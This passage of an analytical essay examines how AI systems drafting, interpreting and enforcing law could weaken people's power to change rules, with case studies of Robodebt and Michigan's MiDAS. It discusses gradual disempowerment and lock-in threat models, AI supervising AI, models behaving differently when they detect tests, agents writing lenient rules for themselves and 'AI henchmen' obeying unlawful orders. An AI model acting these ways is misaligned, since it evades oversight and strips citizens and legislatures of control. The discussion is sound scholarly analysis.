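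American law requires the department to publish most proposed rules, consider public comments and give reasons that will hold up in court, so outsiders get a chance to find mistakes. That chance shrinks as the number of drafts grows. If an office that reviewed ten drafts a year receives fifty with the same staff, each gets a fifth of the attention. The number of people who comment on rules about aviation or gas pipelines doesn't grow either. The quality of review will depend on whether the department uses the time it saves on drafting to check the drafts, and its stated aims suggest it will use that time to write more rules instead.

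Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is a private document rather than law, but Claude models helped draft it. The current version, published in January 2026, sets out the values and conduct the company wants from the models and has final authority over its other guidelines for them. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, wrote most of it, with Joe Carlsmith and other colleagues. The acknowledgements also credit several Claude models, and Anthropic says it collected their feedback on drafts and made some changes in response. By that account, people wrote and reviewed nearly all of the text, a far larger share than in Porto Alegre.

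The models' feedback could expose contradictions or unclear passages in the document. It is weak evidence that the document is right, because Anthropic had trained those models to hold many of the same values, and favourable feedback may only reflect that training.

Claude models have a larger role after the drafting. Anthropic uses them to generate training examples from the constitution and to rank possible answers by how well they fit it. A phrase that Askell wrote therefore affects the next model partly through an earlier model's interpretation of it. Anyone can read the published text and notice an amendment, but only Anthropic can see how these interpretations change between models and correct them.

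## Whether people could lose the power to change rules altogether

Porto Alegre's councillors could have repealed their water-meter law at any meeting, and the city's staff would then have stopped applying it. Several writers worry that a future legislature could hold such a vote without changing how the law is applied. AI systems would draft bills, advise ministers on what existing law means, decide cases and impose penalties. Members would still vote, but they would not be able to understand the law they were voting on or make the machines apply the change.

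No country is close to losing the power to change its rules altogether. The worry depends on predictions about future AI systems, but also on claims about why states obey their legislatures today, which people can already check.

### A state that needs its citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the broadest version of the argument. It has three premises:

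1. States serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. (This is a claim about the present.)
2. AI systems will be able to do most of that work and produce most of the wealth that states tax. (This is an assumption about the future.)
3. Governments will hand the work over, because it saves money and because rival states are doing the same. (Some have started, but nobody knows how far they will go.)

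Some researchers conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over the state, even if no machine seized power and nobody planned it. In this scenario, elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is.

The argument that states respond to people they need rests on evidence from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tax their citizens little. Political scientists disagree about how much such income weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) that oil does hinder democracy, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over much longer periods, found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are also a difficult case for the argument, since governments need their labour less than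 most people's, yet parties court them because they vote.

Votes therefore seem to have some influence of their own. But they have it in countries where human officials count them and carry out the winners' orders, and those officials are among the people AI systems would replace. A state could also tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them.

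### Officials who can refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. About two and a half hours later, the 190 members who had got into the building voted unanimously to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, the court said the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The Assembly had the formal power to end martial law, but it might not have been able to use that power if the soldiers had carried out their orders more willingly.

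Machines that always obey would remove the check that officials provide when they refuse unlawful orders. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten people to carry it out, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If obedient software replaces nine of them, the chance falls to 10 per cent. Real officials don't decide independently, because one refusal can encourage others and one arrest can frighten them, but replacing officials with obedient software would still make a refusal less likely.

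Officials can also refuse to carry out a lawful change. In 2015, after the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide, Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences. A federal judge jailed her for five days, and her deputies issued them instead. The change still took effect because one clerk's refusal didn't stop other officials from issuing licences. If a single AI model did the work of every clerk in the country, a refusal would apply in every office at once.

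History supports the claim that refusal matters. The claim that machines will replace most soldiers and officials is still a prediction.

### Law that changes too fast to follow

In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) considers AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision, once they can outperform people at most intellectual work. He argues that such agents could produce rules that fail several of Fuller's conditions for law. They could issue new rules faster than anyone could learn them, write judgments in reasoning that only machines can read, demand precautions against more risks than a person could monitor, or continuously adjust each rule to the case. He concludes that such rules would be arbitrary power and not law.

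The conditions are sound, but speed is a danger only if rules take effect as fast as machines can write them. Legislatures can prevent that by requiring a delay. American agencies, for example, must normally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. If a system wrote 1,000 rules a day, 30,000 would be waiting to take effect after 30 days. Because a delay doesn't reduce the number of rules, a legislature would also need to limit how many take effect at once.

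Most people can't read a tax statute, but they manage because an accountant can explain it and a judge can check the explanation. Machine-written law would be different if no human expert could check explanations of it. Kolt points out that AI agents might make law more consistent, which would help people follow it. The agents could presumably explain the law in plain words too, but a member of parliament who relied on the explanation would need a way to tell whether it was right.

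If an AI agent drafts a bill, asking another agent to interpret it may not reveal the mistakes. Kolt expects a small number of underlying models to power most legal agents, so both agents may make the same ones. An agent might also write lenient rules for its own activities, such as trading cryptocurrency. Corporations have long influenced the laws that govern them, and Kolt says the law has had mixed success in dealing with them, though legislatures have kept the power to amend company law. The comparison with AI agents is limited because corporations act through people, who can testify against their employer or go to prison.

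He also fears that near-complete enforcement would punish people before they could challenge a law in court. This is less persuasive as a general claim, because Estelle Griswold got into court in Connecticut by being punished. Punishment blocks reform when it takes away the means of challenging the law, for instance by freezing the bank account a person would use to pay a lawyer. A legislature could require a human judge to approve such penalties before they take effect.

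### When AI is needed to regulate AI

Unlike a steam engine, AI could help to write and enforce the rules on its own use. Günther sees an infinite regress in this. If legal systems come to rely on AI to make rules and secure compliance, the rules about using AI will rely on it too. That use of AI will need its own rules, which will also rely on AI, and so on.

Using AI to supervise AI leads to an endless regress only if every level of supervision has to use AI. Human officials raise the same problem, since somebody has to supervise the supervisors. States deal with it by having courts, auditors, journalists and voters check one another, which works imperfectly but doesn't require an endless chain of supervisors.

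A chain of machines checking machines can end wherever a person can check a result without trusting the machine that produced it. Older British speed cameras, for example, measured speed by radar but also took two photographs, half a second apart, of a road with lines painted at known distances. A car doing 50 km/h moves 6.9 metres in that time. Anyone with the photographs could check the radar reading against the distance the car had moved, trusting only the camera's clock.

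Such a check is much harder to devise for a 2,000-page bill. One approach, which AI researchers call scalable oversight, is to have AI systems evaluate other AI systems and report to people. Developers already use AI systems to test others for safety. Günther's regress then continues for several levels, and the approach depends on a person being able to judge the last one. Whether people can judge it when the systems are much more capable than they are is an open empirical question.

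### Keeping the same goals for a million years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, ask how long an institution could go on enforcing its goals. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. All three of their premises are about what would then be possible:

1. An institution could store its goals without loss, in an AI system able to say how they apply to new situations.
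2. It could build other AI systems that pursue those goals, and correct any that drift away from them.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and armed it, it could defend itself against everyone else.

They conclude that it would be feasible for the institution to pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, but they say little about how likely this is.

Storage is the best-supported step because it relies on established mathematics. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1 in 100 chance of damage, and the institution goes by what most copies say. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is

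3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart. The method also preserves mistakes just as well as anything else. It would have kept Colorado's 900 incorrect benefit rules in perfect condition.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that preventing drift is less certain, because AI systems have to keep learning and learning might change their goals. They suggest restarting an AI judge from its original state for each difficult case, giving several copies different descriptions of the case, and comparing their answers. If the copies kept departing from the original goal when they met a particular argument, a cautious institution could shield them from it. That precaution is especially dangerous for people's power to change the rules, because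 a citizen's case for repealing a rule might be such an argument.

Aristotle's judge asked what the legislator would have said if he had been present. The stored judge could come close to giving the founders' actual answer, even about technology they never imagined. It could therefore avoid the rigidity that Hildebrandt fears in code. But living people could still have no way to change the goal, because even good interpretation of a law doesn't give them the power to amend it.

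The scenario also requires people to learn how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. If people failed, they wouldn't necessarily stay in charge. Finnveden and colleagues expect that widespread use of AGI would then more likely end with AI systems ruling in pursuit of goals nobody chose.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

To keep the check that human officials provide, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should serve whoever instructs them but refuse to break the law. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that serves their boss. The law would impose duties on the agents without giving them rights, and a government would have to show that an agent follows the law before using it in sensitive work.

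One argument for testing AI agents in advance uses the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI agent had run the prison, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person and the state is often immune.

Such agents would read statutes and judgments directly and look up changes to them, so nobody would have to translate each law into code, and amendments would be easier to put into effect. An agent could have noticed that Australia's Parliament had replaced "must" with "may", which the old software could not do. Tests on clear law suggest that current models can already do much of the reading. Whether they would refuse an order from a president is a separate question, and passing a test would be weak evidence that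 they would, because models can often tell when they are being tested and behave differently, as Kolt notes. He also notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't include obeying the law among its absolute constraints.

Law-following agents, if they worked, would protect the power to amend laws from the executive. They would refuse a president's order to keep enforcing a repealed law, whereas henchmen would obey it. They would be less helpful where legal change begins with someone breaking the law. For example, an agent that obeyed Connecticut's ban on contraception would not have ordered supplies for Griswold's clinic.

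Even the US Constitution began with a breach of the rules on amendment. Its predecessor, the Articles of Confederation, required every state legislature to agree to a change, but the convention of 1787 declared that its new constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it. A strictly law-following agent would arguably have refused to help. People who stage coups ignore these rules too, though, and it is hard to see how to design an agent that would help the convention but not a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve, and they leave open how strictly agents should obey the law.

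### A valid repeal that the machine rejects

Suppose a country's software suspends the driving licence of anyone who doesn't pay a fine. The parliament has 65 members, and the constitution requires a majority of all members to repeal a law. Members vote 33 to 32 to end the suspensions. The software wrongly calculates that a majority is 34, because it rounds half of 65 up to 33 and then adds one. It therefore treats the repeal as unlawful and keeps suspending licences.

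Lawyers have made the same argument. In December 2018 Guyana's government lost a confidence vote in its 65-member parliament by 33 to 32, then claimed that a majority required 34 votes. The country's Court of Appeal agreed in March 2019. Three months later the Caribbean Court of Justice, Guyana's final court, held that 33 was enough.

What happens to the drivers depends on whose view of the repeal the software must follow:

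| The software follows | If the repeal is valid | If the repeal is invalid or forged |
|---|---|---|
| The minister | Suspensions stop only if the minister accepts the repeal | Suspensions stop if the minister wants them to |
| Its own reading of the law | Suspensions continue, because it counts 34 | Suspensions continue, correctly |
| Its prediction of the final court | Suspensions stop if it predicts correctly | Suspensions continue if it predicts correctly |
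| The official record of laws, until a court rules otherwise | Suspensions stop at once | Suspensions stop wrongly until a court rules |

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss both an agent's own reading of the law and its prediction of how a court would rule. They worry that an agent acting on its own unorthodox conclusions could destabilise the legal order, which gives prediction some appeal. But prediction has practical limits, because some laws that bind the government never come before a court. In Guyana, a system predicting in April 2019 would probably have relied on the latest judgment and chosen 34.

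For this repeal, the software should follow the official record. If parliament's count is wrong, some people who owe fines will have kept driving for a few months, whereas if the software is wrong, people lose their licences under a law that no longer exists. But when a repeal removes a protection, waiting may be safer. Software that stopped organising elections because of a forged repeal would do far more damage than software that waited a week for a court. The legislature should therefore decide in advance which laws stay in force during a dispute. The software could still publicly report possible problems with a repeal, but only a court should be able to act on them.

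A court's ruling also has to change what the machine does. An agent that put its own reading first might conclude that the court had miscounted as well. So the agent has to be designed to follow a final judgment even when it disagrees, and someone it doesn't control has to be able to stop the suspensions. The licensing office also needs staff who can restore licences by hand.

The number of institutions using the same software also matters. Hart held that what counts as law ultimately depends on what a country's officials accept as valid. If the judges, the police and the licensing office all relied on the same model, and it counted 34, there might be no official left who treated the repeal as law.

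### How much control people would keep

Today, people control the courts, the budgets and the electricity supply. The Australian agencies stopped their unlawful cancellations once they decided to, and nothing suggests that any enforcement software now in use could prevent that. But being able to turn software off is much less useful when people can't do its work themselves. A parliament could easily stop funding software that suspends licences, but it could stop funding software that pays pensions only if enough staff still knew how to pay them.

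Engineers can also build systems that accept valid amendments, and for most amendments this would be enough, because nobody disputes the vote. The licence case is difficult because the dispute is about what "valid" means. Engineers can't settle that in advance for every future dispute, so they need to specify whose answer the system should accept.

Some permanence is desirable. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity. Yet it also says that it will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and the judges who interpret the ban serve twelve-year terms. Software could apply the same ban without ever being replaced. In March 1861, the US Congress approved a much worse kind of permanence, an amendment that would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it.

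Very few things should be made permanent, and a procedure for changing rules is much safer to make permanent than a policy. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to resist every source of change except those people endorse, such as democratic voting. The techniques that could lock in a tyrant's goals could then protect democratic voting, provided voters could also change the voting rules.

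The best reason for optimism is that governments adopt new software slowly, which leaves time to act. Kulveit and colleagues believe it is still possible to intervene, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process. They suggest tracking how complex legislation becomes and how large a part AI plays in legal work. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but consider such limits a stopgap, because a country that gives up the gains from AI may fall behind others that don't.

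Slow adoption helps only if somebody uses the time to object, and a gradual handover has no obvious date for doing so. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could also make itself permanent in stages, investing first in a few decades of stability and later in centuries. If a licensing office doesn't replace its last caseworkers when they retire, the next repeal becomes harder to carry out, even though no legislature voted for that.

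## Checking whether the rule still governs

A town can check whether its speed limit still determines whom the cameras fine long before the limit could permanently stop doing so. The system's own reports may only show whether the cameras followed their settings, so an auditor has to compare what happened to particular people with the law in force at the time.

| What the auditor does | Evidence she needs | Result that should worry her |
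|---|---|---|
| Compares a sample of decisions with the statute | The text in force on each date and the original evidence in each file | A lawyer reaches a different answer from the machine |
| Traces a recent amendment to a changed outcome | The amendment's start date, the software's release dates, and decisions from before and after | Outcomes changed late or not at all |
| Finds an official who can stop a case | A name, a log of past stops and a live test | Nobody has ever stopped one, or the case carries on anyway |
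| Follows a successful appeal to its remedy | The ruling, the repayment and a list of similar cases | The winner gets her money back and nobody else does |
| Asks who can state the rule the machine applied | Separate written answers from an official, a programmer and the supplier | The answers differ, or nobody can give one |

### How many decisions to check

To compare past decisions with the statute, the auditor picks some at random and gives each file, without the machine's answer, to a lawyer or an experienced caseworker. That person works out the right result from the statute and the original evidence, such as payslips or photographs. Figures from the agency's database aren't enough, because they may already contain the mistake.

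If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one wrong decision is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 contains at least one error about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a sample of 150 does about 95 per cent of the time. Finding no errors in a sample of 50 is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is low. An agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year could be getting 2,000 of them wrong, and a sample of 50 would still contain no errors more than one time in three.

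Random sampling also misses errors that are concentrated in a rare kind of decision. Australia unlawfully cancelled about 36 job seekers' payments a month, in a system covering some 640,000 people. A random sample of 150 people would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including one of a given month's cancellations. But every one was unlawful, so an auditor could have found the problem by comparing a single cancellation file with the amended section. Auditors should sample each kind of decision separately, starting with the kinds that do the most harm.

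The Commonwealth Ombudsman asked for something similar in 2023, when Services Australia was correcting a different error in how it had divided people's income. According to a decision published by the freedom-of-information site Right to Know, he wanted a statistically significant sample that covered underpayments, tribunal decisions and debts referred for prosecution as well as ordinary debts.

Checking more decisions doesn't help if the auditor compares them with the wrong document. Suppose the software perfectly follows a specification that misstates the law. An auditor who compares decisions with the specification can't find a mismatch, so p is zero and the formula gives 1 − 1ⁿ = 0, whether she checks 50 decisions or all of them. A larger sample only makes her more confident in the false conclusion that the software follows the law. The tests that missed the change from "must" to "may"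 had this flaw.

### Amendments, stops and appeals

To trace an amendment, the auditor records when it took effect, when somebody changed the software, and when the amendment first changed someone's result. She needs to find a decision that came out differently, since a release note shows only that a programmer changed the code. If the amendment matters only in unusual cases and none has come up, she can invent one and run it through the system.

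An empty log of stopped cases could mean that no case needed stopping, or that human reviewers went along with the machine, as they often do. So the auditor should also ask to watch the official halt a test case, because the order may have no effect. In Australia, software cancelled 45 people's payments after an official had paused that kind of cancellation.

After a successful appeal, the auditor checks that the agency repaid the winner and corrected her record, then looks for other people whom the program treated in the same way. Unless the agency learns from the result, each of them has to win the same argument again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* urges every agency whose decisions a tribunal can review to learn from the results systematically.

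Asking people to state the rule is the easiest check. If the official says the tolerance is 5 km/h and the supplier says 7, the auditor knows before opening a file that at least one of them is wrong. Nobody can write out the complete rule a language model applies, so for those systems she has to rely on tests with matched cases.

### A review that could give no assurance

In December 2024 the Australian employment department, DEWR, hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether its compliance system for job seekers followed the law. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) compared the legislation and policy with the department's written business rules, and those rules with the code. Reviewers worked both from the statute to the code and from the code back to the statute.

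Deloitte found that 83 of 368 business rules, fewer than a quarter, had a clear legal or policy basis and worked in the code as specified. It rated 192 as partially met and 62 as not met, and found no evidence either way for the other 31.

This doesn't mean that three quarters of the decisions were wrong. A rule could count as "not met" because no law supported it or because the code left it out, and these problems need opposite repairs. Deloitte also warned that the ratings were partly subjective because the department had so little documentation to map from.

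That lack of documentation was the main reason Deloitte could give no assurance. Nobody had kept a record linking sections of the Act to business rules and business rules to code, so staff had to reverse-engineer the system to explain one person's penalty. Programmers had often changed the compliance logic with quick fixes, without consulting lawyers or policy staff. The Act reserves some decisions for the department's Secretary or an official using her powers, but Deloitte received no record of a human making any of them.

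Deloitte nevertheless reported a "detected" error rate of less than 0.01 per cent and said this didn't justify suspending the whole framework. The figure is much less reassuring than it looks. It includes 1,326 people harmed by three known faults, but not the 964 whose payments the agencies had unlawfully cancelled. The denominator is a caseload made up mostly of people who never faced a serious penalty. The rate also covers only errors that were found, and Deloitte considered the system very hard to check.

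The department was more cautious and kept the payment reductions and cancellations on hold, as DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report* (2025) confirms.

Deloitte's work was advisory, not a formal audit, and did not cover whether individual decisions were lawful. DEWR commissioned a separate legal review for that. Deloitte had to reissue its report in September 2025 to correct faulty citations and errors in its summary of a court case about Robodebt, though it said the findings were unaffected.

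### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, claimed repayments from people who had received welfare benefits. Comparing a few files with the statute could have exposed its error at the start. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Under the Youth Allowance rules, for example, income counts in the fortnight in which it is "first earned, derived or received" (Federal Court of Australia, 2025). The scheme instead took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

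Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The benefit is $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. Her income for the year is $26,000, so the program assumes she earned $1,000 every fortnight.

| | Under the statute | Under averaging |
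|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $550 | $100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,150 | $1,300 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount all year, so a test file about such a person would have passed. But ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes how Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert, analysed government data and found that almost nobody on these benefits had completely stable earnings.

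The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. A government that claims a debt must normally have evidence for it. Under this scheme, when the figures differed, the program sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update her income. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find enough evidence, it treated the average as her real income and demanded repayment. Some claims went back to 2010–11. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a judgment approving a settlement with the victims, Murphy (2021) noted that people often struggled to get payslips and bank statements from years earlier.

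People who appealed often won. By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace officials' decisions with its own, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. Murphy criticised the government for neither following these rulings nor appealing, since an appeal would have let a court decide the question. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, a later royal commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal refused to rely on averaging and 114 in which it accepted the method.

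Those rulings did little for anyone else, because someone with an identical debt had no way of finding out that others had won. At the tribunal's first tier, hearings were private, the applicant was the only party present, and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech on the Federal Court of Australia's website.

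The department received the rulings, but the manager of its appeals branch admitted to the royal commission that she had never read the best-known one, from 2017. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year, so its staff could have read them, or at least sorted them by the reason the department had lost.

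### How the scheme got past its checks

In late 2014 government lawyers warned Robodebt's designers that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and claimed that how income was assessed would not change, according to passages from the royal commission quoted by Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

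The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme after heavy public criticism and concluded in April 2017 that it was operating consistently with the legislation. The scheme ran for another two and a half years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It called both acts serious corrupt conduct but said there was too little admissible evidence for criminal charges. It cleared four other people.

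Officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice but claimed that it concerned an earlier, different version of the scheme. The royal commission found that officials had deliberately withheld the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown that the claim was false. An auditor who asks for legal advice should therefore also ask for the question the lawyers were answering.

The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, advised against averaging in September 2019. Two months later, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government accepted that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The royal commission linked the scheme to several suicides.

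The government cancelled the debts, promised to refund what it had collected and paid a further $112 million under the 2021 settlement. Murphy saw little evidence at that point that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. Based on these, the victims added a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

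The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That figure seems to include about $1 billion in false debts that the government never collected, because $1,763 million in false debts plus settlements of $112 million and $548.5 million comes to $2,423.5 million. The refunds and the two settlements cost about $1.4 billion. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

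### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, which is worse than telling them they owe money. MiDAS wrongly accused at least 20,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

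A state review found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings the computer had made on its own were wrong (reported by Associated Press, 2017). At that rate, an auditor who compared just two randomly chosen findings with the evidence would have had a 99.5 per cent chance of discovering at least one mistake (1 − 0.07²).

Michigan's auditor found that only 8 per cent of the fraud findings survived an appeal. He also found that in 2014 the agency had not given people proper notice of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time. A small number of appeals therefore did not show that the system was working.

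The agency said its staff would double-check the computer's findings starting in the autumn of 2015. But during the pandemic, the same software made it hard to punish real fraud. In its reply to a later audit, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that MiDAS "was not programmed" to let officials decide certain kinds of fraud on emergency claims, including some in which a person had submitted false documents. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, auditors also found that the agency had set penalties too low about half the time and may have missed $840 million as a result.

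### Warning signs in both systems

Both programs treated a missing reply as proof. An agency can measure how much it relies on this by finding the share of adverse decisions in which the person never replied. If the share is high, it should call a random sample of those people and ask whether they received and understood the letter.

Robodebt also estimated a person's earnings in each fortnight from a yearly total. People who sued over MiDAS alleged that the software similarly spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks. An auditor should be suspicious whenever the law applies a test to a short period but the data cover a longer one, particularly if the people affected have irregular work.

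The clearest sign was that most people who challenged the machine's reasoning won, while the machine went on making the same kind of decision. The tribunal refused to rely on averaging in about four in five of the cases the royal commission counted, and Michigan lost 92 per cent of its fraud appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the success rate on appeal can overstate the overall error rate, but in Michigan the error rate among all the computer's fraud findings was just as bad. When an agency starts losing most of its appeals, it should check a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed, and stop making decisions of that kind until it has the results.
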